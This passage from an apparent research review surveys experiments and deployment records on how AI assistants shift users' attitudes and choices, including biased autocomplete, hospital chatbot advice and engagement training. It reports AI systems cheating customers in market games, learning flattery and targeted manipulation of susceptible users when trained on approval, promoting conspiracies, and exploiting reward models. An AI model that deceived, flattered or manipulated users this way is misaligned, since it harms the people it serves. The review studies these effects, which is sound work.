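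Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware that its suggestions were biased. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale.

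Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. The suggestions also changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers' explanation is that people who accept a suggestion write the biased view themselves, and people tend to adopt views they have expressed. This explanation is incomplete if, as Particle.news also reports, attitudes moved even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

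Warnings may work better against a chatbot that argues openly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as politically biased. One plausible reason is that readers can answer an argument, but a suggested ending to a half-written sentence doesn't look like one. The bicycle company's list of requirements was closer to an autocomplete suggestion, since the assistant was helping the owner write it.

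### Covert and open argument

People in all these experiments spent time on a topic because a researcher asked them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when the topic has to come up by itself. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

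Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

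Secrecy is unlikely to explain the small effect, since the moral chatbot and the biased writing assistants also had hidden aims. A better explanation may be that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, or stop after a sentence or two when they do. If so, the finding is much less reassuring about subjects that users raise than about those they don't. The bicycle company's owner, for example, raised the subject and had no settled view for the assistant to overcome.

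When people do engage with an AI on a topic, it can be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, and their effect on real donations to Save the Children was nearly three times that of the canvassers. Their advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

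Persuasion by information can look like learning even when the information is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Belief in the theory rose when the model was told to argue for it and fell when the model was told to argue against it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than those that debunked them, and came away with more trust in AI. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward the models that promoted conspiracies. However, the misled participants changed their minds back when the researchers corrected the false claims, which suggests that the models had changed what people believed but not what they cared about.

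### How long the effects last

The experiments followed people for very different lengths of time.

| What people did | Last measurement | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed a dilemma with a thinking partner | Next task, same session | No detectable difference from readers |
| Discussed immoral acts with a persuasive chatbot | 14–16 days | Ratings still changed, though some undiscussed ones had drifted too |
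| Used ChatGPT daily for personal topics | End of the 28 days | 11.6 points more would choose AI |
| Used a covertly persuasive chatbot | End of the eight weeks | 1 point on a policy question |

Other studies of political persuasion found effects that partly persisted. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, while attempts to make them more confident had no such effect.

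The results probably differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. In the moral judgement study, participants again judged the same acts they had discussed, and may have remembered their last answer. In the thinking-partner study, participants answered questions about their general values after a new, unrelated dilemma. An assistant could therefore have a lasting effect on someone's view of one subject while its effect on their general values disappears within the hour.

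A brief effect can still matter if people act on it. An owner who writes a purchasing list straight after talking to an assistant may have different priorities by the evening, but a contract based on that list still runs for a year. The effects also fade only if the conversations stop, and many people use an assistant every day. None of these experiments shows whether repeated small shifts accumulate or whether people get used to them.

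### What random assignment settles

Random assignment can show that a conversation with an assistant caused a change, but only on average and only relative to what the other group did. When AI's share rises by 11.6 points, about 12 people in every 100 could have switched to it with nobody switching away, or 25 could have switched to it and 13 away. The average is about the same in both cases, but many more people changed their minds in the second.

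The experiments provide little evidence about whether people welcomed the change. Participants liked the assistants whether or not the assistants had shifted their views, so their satisfaction is not enough to show that they did. Researchers could ask participants on the first day which changes in themselves they would welcome, then at the end show them the chatbot's instructions and their own earlier answers, and let them answer again. Christman's history standard requires roughly this. Rahman and colleagues told participants afterwards that the study had measured changes in their values, so they could have found out whether participants stood by their new answers by asking one more question.

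It is also unclear whether any of these changes benefited a provider. The researchers chose the direction of change in the persuasion experiments, and nobody chose one for the thinking partner. The growing demand for AI in the month-long trial suits companies that sell AI, but demand would also grow if the product were good. The AI equivalent of the drugstore request in the Beijing antibiotics experiment would vary what the developer stands to gain while keeping the user's problem the same.

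## Experiments that trace the provider's interest into the user's choices

Influence counts as inducement only if it serves the provider's interest. Most of the persuasion experiments can't test for this because the researchers chose what the chatbots would argue for. Other experiments start with a developer's or seller's interest, either real or assigned by the researchers, and test whether it affects what people choose.

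### A chatbot for hospital patients

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in the summer of 2025. Patients who booked online with any of 117 doctors had an even chance of receiving a link to a medical chatbot, usually about a day before the appointment. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and gave advice. A typical consultation at the hospital lasted nine minutes. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits.

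The researchers had another language model classify what the chatbot told patients in 1,192 exchanges.

| Subject | Patient mentioned it | Chatbot mentioned it | Share of the chatbot's mentions that recommended it without any caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 8.5% | 58.2% | 94.5% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 0.8% | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Antibiotics | 0.1% | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Other medicines | 11.4% | 58.9% | 19.1% |

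The chatbot usually raised these subjects itself. Users of the covertly persuasive political chatbot may rarely have brought up economic policy, whereas a patient who describes a sore foot gives a chatbot good reason to mention an X-ray.

Treatment moved in the same direction as the advice. Patients who received the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from an average of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from an average of 23%. Prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.2 points and those for antibiotics by 1.5 points. Total spending hardly changed.

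These averages include many patients who ignored the link. A fall of 4.6 points across the 5,828 visits in the chatbot group means that about 268 fewer visits ended in a prescription. But patients used the chatbot before only 998 of those visits, or 17.1%. If the link had no effect on patients who ignored it, the whole reduction came from those 998 visits, which is a fall of about 27 points among users. The same calculation gives a rise of about 16 points in testing among users.

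The 27-point figure applies only to the kind of patient who used the chatbot when offered it, and these patients were more likely to be young, male and employed. The figure would be too high if the hospital's message encouraging patients to try the chatbot led some to consult a different AI tool instead.

The effect depended heavily on the doctor. Prescribing fell by about 10 points and testing rose by about 9 among doctors who said in a survey after the trial that what patients learn elsewhere is very helpful. Among the rest, prescribing fell by 3.5 points and testing barely changed. This suggests that the chatbot worked through what patients said in the consultation. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether patients asked for tests or whether doctors ordered them to protect themselves against patients who seemed less deferential. They think requests are more likely, since defensive testing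 wouldn't require doctors to be open to patients' ideas.

### Satisfaction and later visits

After their appointments, 83.3% of the chatbot group said they were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of other patients. After adjusting for differences between patients and doctors, the gap was 3.2 points, which could be due to chance. The share who intended to follow the doctor's advice fully was 4.1 points lower in the chatbot group, a difference less easily explained by chance. However, only 13% of patients answered the survey, and hospital records show that patients in the chatbot group bought their medicines and completed their tests about as often as the others.

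Of the chatbot's users who answered, 84% rated it very helpful. A developer that tracked only this rating would have been pleased, even though the chatbot may have made patients slightly less satisfied with their doctors. Neither rating measures whether the patients got better care.

The trial also included 62 doctors whose patients never received the link. Patients without the chatbot got much the same treatment from these doctors as from doctors who also saw chatbot users. So the doctors who saw chatbot users don't seem to have changed their general habits, and any difference between the two groups of doctors disappeared when the trial ended.

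The patients may have changed more. When those from the chatbot group returned between October and December, months after their links had expired, their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, from an average of 21%, though they received as many prescriptions as other patients. This is the trial's best evidence that the chatbot changed what patients wanted, but it is weak, because the difference is on the edge of statistical significance and some patients may have kept asking other chatbots for advice.

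### Explanations for the chatbot's advice

Chen and colleagues trace the advice to developers' fear of legal liability. A developer could be held liable if its model recommends a drug and the patient comes to harm, whereas the patient and the health system bear the cost of a needless test. The researchers cite OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which list protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their objectives.

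They also sent the patients' opening messages to six other well-known models. Every model recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of mentions, but for medicines the figure ranged from 10% to 56%. The researchers argue that caution about medicines would vary less between models if it reflected only the medical evidence.

That is a good argument that developers' choices matter, but it doesn't show that liability drove those choices. The trial varied who had access to the chatbot, not what its developer stood to lose, so the evidence that liability shaped the advice comes from the chat logs and company policies. Caution also differed between models from the same developer, which presumably faced similar legal risks for both.

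Good medicine could also explain much of the pattern. A chatbot can't examine patients, so there are sound medical reasons for it to suggest tests and warn against self-treatment. Chinese hospitals have also overprescribed antibiotics for years. McGuire's definition of inducement requires that the developer thought the advice was bad for patients, and nothing in the trial suggests that it did, even if it benefited from the advice.

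The hospital that sent out the links would also benefit from advice to have a test and be wary of drugs. Since the ban on drug markups, Chinese hospitals have made no profit on medicines but have continued to earn money from tests. The hospital probably didn't arrange the advice, because the other models had no connection to it and gave similar advice. But a researcher who saw only the treatment records could attribute the treatments to the developer's interest, the hospital's interest or sound medical advice.

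### AI sellers in a market game

In a laboratory game, researchers can set what a seller gains from each kind of advice. Erlei used such a game to study credence goods, services whose buyers can't tell whether they needed them. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and solving it is worth 10 to the customer. The cheap remedy costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Customers see the sellers' prices, but only the seller learns which problem a customer has. A customer who stays away gets 1.6.

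One of the AI sellers charged 3 for the cheap remedy and 7 for the expensive one. At these prices, an honest seller earns 1 from either remedy. But in the version of the game without rules, a seller can supply the cheap remedy, which costs the seller 2, and charge 7 for the expensive one, earning 5.

| | Small problem: customer gets | Small problem: seller gets | Big problem: customer gets | Big problem: seller gets |
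|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest treatment | 10 − 3 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| Cheap remedy at the higher price | 10 − 7 = 3 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 0 − 7 = −7 | 7 − 2 = 5 |

On average, fraud raises the seller's earnings from 1 to 5 and turns the customer's gain of 5 into a loss of 2. It also halves their combined gain, from 6 to 3, because big problems go unsolved.

The AI seller, instructed to maximise its own earnings, cheated every customer in this way. Only about 30% of human sellers, who could have done the same, intended to cheat anyone. In a market with four human sellers and four customers, the sellers earned 3.2 in total and the customers 7.4. With the AI sellers in the example, the sellers earned 9.3 and the customers lost 0.3. The AI sellers earned more even though they attracted fewer customers. Between 44% and 50% of people did business with an AI seller in the games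 without rules, compared with 66% with a human seller.

A rule that sellers must solve the customer's problem made the AI markets about as efficient as the human ones. But two of the three versions of the AI seller still earned more than twice as much as human sellers, at their customers' expense. The third version, which had learned from records of games between AI systems, set much lower prices, so its customers did better than those of human sellers.

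The AI played on behalf of people who kept its earnings, which gave them a reason to use it. Its dishonesty follows largely from its instructions, so the experiment is better evidence of what a selfish objective does than of how often companies choose one. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, also tended to cheat in simulations where it had no stated objective.

### Disclosed and hidden objectives

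Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI. Each seller played some games in which they could choose the AI's objective, such as maximising the combined earnings of seller and customer, and others in which the AI always maximised the seller's earnings. Only some customers could see the objective. The table gives the results for games with no rules on treatment or prices.

| Objective of the AI | Could customers see it? | Share of possible gains achieved | Average per customer | Average per seller |
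|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the seller | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the seller | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the seller's earnings | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the seller's earnings | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Disclosure made the market more efficient only when sellers had a choice of objectives. Customers could then switch from selfish AI sellers, whose share of customers' choices fell from 53% to 11%, to more generous ones. When every AI served its seller alone, disclosure reduced the share of customers who did business with anyone from 70% to 56%. Customers in this case were better off on average because fewer of them got cheated, but the market as a whole did no better.

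Sellers earned most when their AI had a selfish objective and customers didn't know, so each seller had a reason to prefer secrecy. Customers, however, did far better when they could see which objective the seller had chosen. When sellers made that choice, they didn't know that customers might see it, so those who picked a generous objective weren't doing it to attract business.

An AI agent acting for a customer may not protect them from a self-interested seller. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers. In single-round games without rules, the buyers avoided all sellers except those instructed to maximise combined earnings. Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices, and nearly all buyers were trading by the fourth round. But self-interested sellers still planned to give the cheap remedy to almost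 every buyer with a big problem. The buyers had looked for low prices and given little attention to which remedy earned the seller more.

Reputation had mixed effects. With self-interested sellers, four buyers earned a total of 55 over the whole game when they could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and 160 when they couldn't. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated objective, recognition raised buyers' earnings from 103 to 184. Changing the sellers' objective was more reliable. Sellers told to care about fairness or combined earnings rarely undertreated anyone, though those told to care about fairness often supplied the expensive remedy when the cheap one would have worked.

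### Training on simulated approval

A developer can also produce a self-serving assistant without instructing it to be selfish, because training on approval may reward influencing whoever gives the approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on small models that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the small models on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

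Some of the simulated users approved of answers that were bad for them. Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to give these users such answers, including flattery, false reassurance and encouragement to make harmful choices.

This happened even when only 2% of the users in one setting could be influenced in this way. The model learned to recognise them from background information and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Suppose that 98 of every 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of flattery. Training would favour a model that can tell them apart, because it can get 100 thumbs-up, compared with 98 for giving everyone sound advice and two for flattering everyone.

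Selective influence is hard to detect. If a model targets 2 users in 100, a test that averages over all users mostly measures how it treats the other 98. Williams and colleagues found that scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change after the harmful training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved some test scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in one it replaced an obvious form of deception with a subtler one.

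The researchers built the susceptible users into the simulation, so their results can't show how many real people would respond the same way. The simulated users also had no lives outside the conversation in which their wants could change. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as an early demonstration that training on approval can produce selective influence without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues also point to a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback led models to mislead real human evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct.

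### Training on real users

Later work replaced the simulated users with real ones. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 was an accidental example, and Meta has since described a deliberate and much longer effort. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. Paid raters chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. It also trained other models on real conversations to predict whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to help select examples for further training.

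Meta tested each new version by randomly assigning some users to it for a week and leaving others with the old one. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them, among people who used them at all.

This experiment randomly assigned real users to different versions and measured an outcome in which the company has an obvious commercial interest. But people also spend more time with a product when it improves. During the project, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and characters that stay in role are better company. Engagement figures can't distinguish this kind of improvement from a growing desire to chat that users would rather not have.

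Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, an unusually high rate, but users of the new version chatted 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat rates above 65% as a warning. This safeguard protects the company from changes that put users off, but it would not catch an influence that leads them to chat more.

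*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes similar work from 2025, in which Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict positive reactions from live users. Their system did better with real users, but training also pushed it to seek positive reactions in ways they had to balance against helpfulness and safety. The 2026 paper proposes predicting several kinds of behaviour over different periods, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and penalise it. This proposal, like OpenAI's plan to give weight to long-term satisfaction, would help only if users eventually became dissatisfied.

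### Realism, incentives and wants

The experiments that give researchers the most control over incentives are also the least realistic.

| Experiment | Realism | Control over the provider's incentive | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital trial | High: real patients, doctors and treatment | None: the developer's liability did not vary | Choices: prescriptions and tests that patients and doctors settled on together |
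| Market games with people | Moderate: real people and money, artificial problems | Full: researchers set the costs, rules and available objectives | Choices: whether to buy, and from whom. The rules fixed what customers wanted |
| Market games between AI agents | Low: no people | Full | Choices by software |
| Training on simulated approval | Low: no people | High: researchers decided what earned approval | The model's answers and the simulated users' reactions |
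| Meta's tests | High: real users of a commercial product | Little: the company pursued engagement throughout | Choices: how often and how much people chatted |

Each of these results comes from a different system, so they can't simply be combined. The games and the simulated training show that a selfish objective, or a reward for approval, can change what an AI system does. The hospital trial shows that an AI system's advice can change what happens to real people, but that advice may have had nothing to do with the developer's interests. Meta's tests come closest to tracing a commercial aim through to users' behaviour, but they don't show whether the extra chatting was good for anyone.

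It is harder to tell whether a change in people's choices reflects a change in what they want. A patient who asks for a scan after talking to a chatbot probably still wants to be healthy and now believes that a scan would help. The hospital trial did not survey patients on what mattered to them, such as avoiding side effects or being certain of the diagnosis, so it can't show whether their ends or criteria also changed.

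The market games have the opposite difficulty, because their rules fix what customers value. Erlei can call a sale fraudulent because solving the problem is defined as worth 10 to the customer. If a seller could persuade customers to value a solution at 4, the researcher would have to choose between the old value and the new one to calculate how much they had lost. The thinking-partner experiment measured people's values directly, but nobody in it stood to gain from which way those values shifted.

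## Records of deployed assistants

Developers have records of conversations in which people chose what to discuss with an assistant, whereas researchers chose the topics in most of the experiments. These records cover far more conversations than an experiment could, including many about private matters, but they don't show what people would have wanted without the assistant.

### Moral judgments in Claude conversations

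Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values.

The researchers call the second of these value judgment distortion, and it comes closest to a change in what someone wants. In their example, a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest knows that the forest matters ecologically. While talking to an assistant, the person comes under pressure, without noticing it, to put economic needs first. The person has the facts right, but the judgment no longer fits their values, which the researchers define as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations.

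Transcripts rarely show the user's principles, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion, meaning how far the user handed moral judgment over to Claude. They compare this to a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and explains the illness. The doctor has similar power, and whether it harms the patient depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers best.

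A small AI model first discarded conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as requests for code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the remaining 110,233 according to written instructions. The examples below come from those instructions, and the rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for value judgment distortion | Example | Share of all conversations |
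|---|---|---|
| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop answering someone after three dates, and the assistant says it was | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | A user asks again and again whether they are being selfish about a sister's wedding | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | A user asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person | 1 in 2,100 |

About 700 conversations were severe cases. In the moderate and severe cases, Claude most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner toxic. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely argued with them.

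The model had instructions not to count agreement with a judgment the user had already expressed, or practical help with a goal the user had already chosen. The bicycle company's owner wanted practical help with customer service, so that conversation would probably have counted as harmless. The charity worker's conversation might have too, because the instructions for action distortion generally allow help with professional documents unless they involve ethical or political judgments. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how often assistants change people's criteria for buying software or doing their jobs.

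### How far to trust the ratings

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for distortion and four for related risks such as emotional attachment. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test, because there are only four levels and a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

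The researchers deliberately included extra severe cases among the 50, so the check can't show how often the model rates an ordinary conversation as severe. If it did so once in every 4,200 conversations, half of the reported severe cases would be false alarms. In a separate test, the first model wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

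A bigger limitation is that nobody measured users' values before and after they talked to Claude. The researchers looked for signs that users had adopted judgments at odds with their own values, and found none in the main sample. But they had no confirmed example to test this part of the method on, and someone whose values had changed would have little reason to mention it.

The study also has no comparison group, so we don't know whether Claude's users deferred to it more than they would have deferred to a friend or priest on a question like whether to leave a partner. The data come from one developer, Anthropic, whose own model did the rating, and two of the four researchers gave Anthropic as their affiliation. The researchers did publish an unflattering result, along with the instructions they gave the model, so other developers could repeat the analysis on their own records. But outsiders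 can't check the original conversations.

### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it wasn't only because people who talk about relationships give higher ratings.

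This is a problem for any method that treats user approval as success. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of an assistant. When a user asks whether their partner is selfish, one version says yes and the other asks what the user expects from a partner. If users prefer a verdict, the developer will release the first version and may train the next one on its ratings. The developer would then be rewarding the assistant for replacing users' judgment, which the developer relies on to evaluate it.

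The ratings don't prove that users prefer verdicts, however. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more reserved reply. People who readily defer to an assistant may also rate it highly whatever it tells them.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a reward model. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best. The answers it picked took over the user's judgment about as often as the others did. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, but it neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse.

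About 270 conversations in the main sample (0.018%) showed signs that users had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and told Claude things like "it wasn't me". In the sample with ratings, conversations with signs that users had acted against their values, or adopted judgments that weren't their own, got fewer thumbs-up than average. This result is partly circular, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to praise it.

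Still, these cases show that someone can welcome an answer and wish an hour later that they had ignored it. They also show that regret is a limited warning sign. A user who says "I should have listened to my own intuition" still has the intuition, so Claude helped them act against what they wanted without changing what they wanted. A user whose values had changed to fit the advice would have nothing to regret. Similarly, users who adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them kept giving high ratings.

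### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Users' attachment to GPT-4o became public when OpenAI took the model away. Before that, in April 2025, OpenAI had released an update that made the model flatter users. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. It withdrew the update and restored an earlier version of the same model.

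In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that so many paying customers asked for it back that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some people had grown attached to the model, which was known for people-pleasing responses.

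OpenAI (2026) later reported that some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company said it used this feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users controls for how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Developers could still use it in their own products.

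The 0.1% figure for daily GPT-4o use probably understates the remaining demand, because only paying subscribers could select older models (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026). If the figure refers to all users and 5% of them paid, for example, then 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

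In one sense, OpenAI's product created the preference that the company satisfied by restoring GPT-4o, because nobody could miss the model before using it. Hayek could say the same of Jane Austen's readers, who could not have missed her novels before reading them. It matters more what GPT-4o's users missed, and users who missed different things would have sent OpenAI much the same complaint. Some may have built working routines around the model and needed time to adapt. Others may always have wanted a warm listener and finally found one. Still others may have come to depend on it in a way they would have rejected at the start.

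The later fall in use doesn't settle the matter. Users may have lost the habit, found enough warmth in GPT-5.2, or left ChatGPT. Better evidence would have to come from the users themselves:

- **Blind comparisons.** People who wanted GPT-4o back could rate unlabelled answers from it and from its replacement. If they reliably chose GPT-4o's, they were responding to something in the answers. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they were probably missing something else, such as a familiar name.
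- **Random assignment of new subscribers.** OpenAI could give each new subscriber one of the two models for several months and then offer a free choice. If each group preferred the model it had used, use itself creates much of the preference. This is plausible, since a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT increased demand for AI in the randomised trial by Shi and colleagues.
- **Questions before and after.** New users could say what part they want an assistant to play in their lives. Months after losing the model, they could say whether they were glad it had gone. Someone who felt relieved would resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

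Inducement alone doesn't explain OpenAI's behaviour either. Bringing the model back for subscribers protected its income, but a company that only wanted to exploit users' attachment probably wouldn't have retired the model six months later. But by then OpenAI had tried to build the qualities those users missed into newer models.

### Advertising in assistants

That same week, on 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements to American adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its low-cost Go plan. It later announced trials in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. People on the free plan can opt out of the ads if they accept fewer messages a day. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and that it labels ads and keeps them separate from the answers.

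By August, ads were appearing on 25–30% of commercial queries in a test of 50,000 prompts by the marketing firm SE Ranking, according to *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026). Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* covers an audit in which researchers used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. In early 2026, Search Engine Journal reported that Anthropic was advertising its refusal to carry ads, while Google showed them in its AI search summaries but not in its Gemini assistant.

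To test OpenAI's promise, researchers would have to compare answers to the same question with and without an ad, not just count ads. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a laboratory comparison of this kind by a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. The team gave 12 AI models 33 medical cases written by doctors, each with a choice of treatments. Sometimes they put a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

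When the ads shifted the models' recommendations, it was often from one medically appropriate treatment to another, so a doctor who checked the answers one at a time might have found nothing wrong. The ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs. When the models explained their choices in their own words, they mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time.

This experiment shows that advertising can change a model's advice if the model reads the ad, but not that ChatGPT's ads do so. OpenAI displays ads separately, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* notes that the company doesn't place them near sensitive topics such as health. The researchers also didn't study whether the changed recommendations affected what patients took or wanted.

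Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models and reported that one short instruction from the user removed the effect of sponsorship in every model, although this remedy did not cover harmful sponsored products. But a comparison table is useful only if it has the relevant columns, so users, like doctors' patients, benefit from knowing what to ask for. If the bicycle company's owner had asked for a table based on the assistant's list of requirements, it would have had no column for technical advice.

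Advertising could also improve an assistant. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which ads make the service less useful to consumers but also give the developer a reason to improve it, because a better service makes the ads more valuable. The model doesn't measure which effect is larger in practice.

A developer that sells advertising gains when users talk more about things to buy, even if the model never sees an ad. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) explains that advertisers can pay OpenAI per view or per click. If a developer trained an assistant to increase this income, the assistant might learn to treat more of people's problems as reasons to shop. Comparing answers with and without an ad would not detect this, because the same trained model would have written both.

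## How organisations come to require what vendors offer

Organisations usually set out what they want in a written list of requirements. Several people negotiate the list, and it is then used to choose the winning product. Researchers have studied how these lists form mainly through interviews, surveys and documents, and the evidence is much more limited than it is for individuals. None of the studies of AI buyers below randomly assigned organisations to different advisers or recorded what the organisations wanted before they met a vendor. These studies are better evidence of where vendors could influence requirements than of how often they do.

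### Criteria that form during grading

Organisations often judge an AI system by grading a sample of its outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software professionals do this. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept working out those criteria as they graded. The study introduced the term "criteria drift" for this.

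In the standard task, a language model had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble automatic checks on its answers. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, and participants marked sample answers good or bad so that the tool could choose the checks that best matched their marks.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria. They added new ones when they found unexpected kinds of mistakes, and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model did. Two participants at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, both wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

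A change like that can raise the pass rate a lot without any improvement in the model. Suppose every answer lists three entities, and 40 of the 100 answers include one that isn't a proper noun. The model passes 60% of the time under the first rule and 100% under the second.

The new rule may still be the better one. Someone who wants to know what people are tweeting about could realise that "marathon" is a useful answer although it isn't a proper noun. They would have discovered what they needed, so they could explain how the new rule serves their purpose and would apply it to rival products too. If they relaxed the rule only because the model kept breaking it, they would have fitted their standard to the product. Like Elster's country-dweller, they would then tend to change their mind when something better became available.

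Adding a criterion after a system makes an unexpected mistake is usually healthy, since it makes the test harder for that system. It is more doubtful to add one because a product does something impressive.

Seven participants asked EvalGen for suggestions before grading anything, and eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions matched what they wanted. The tool may have guessed well. But like the bicycle company's owner, people who had not yet written down their own criteria could not easily tell a good guess from an idea they had just adopted.

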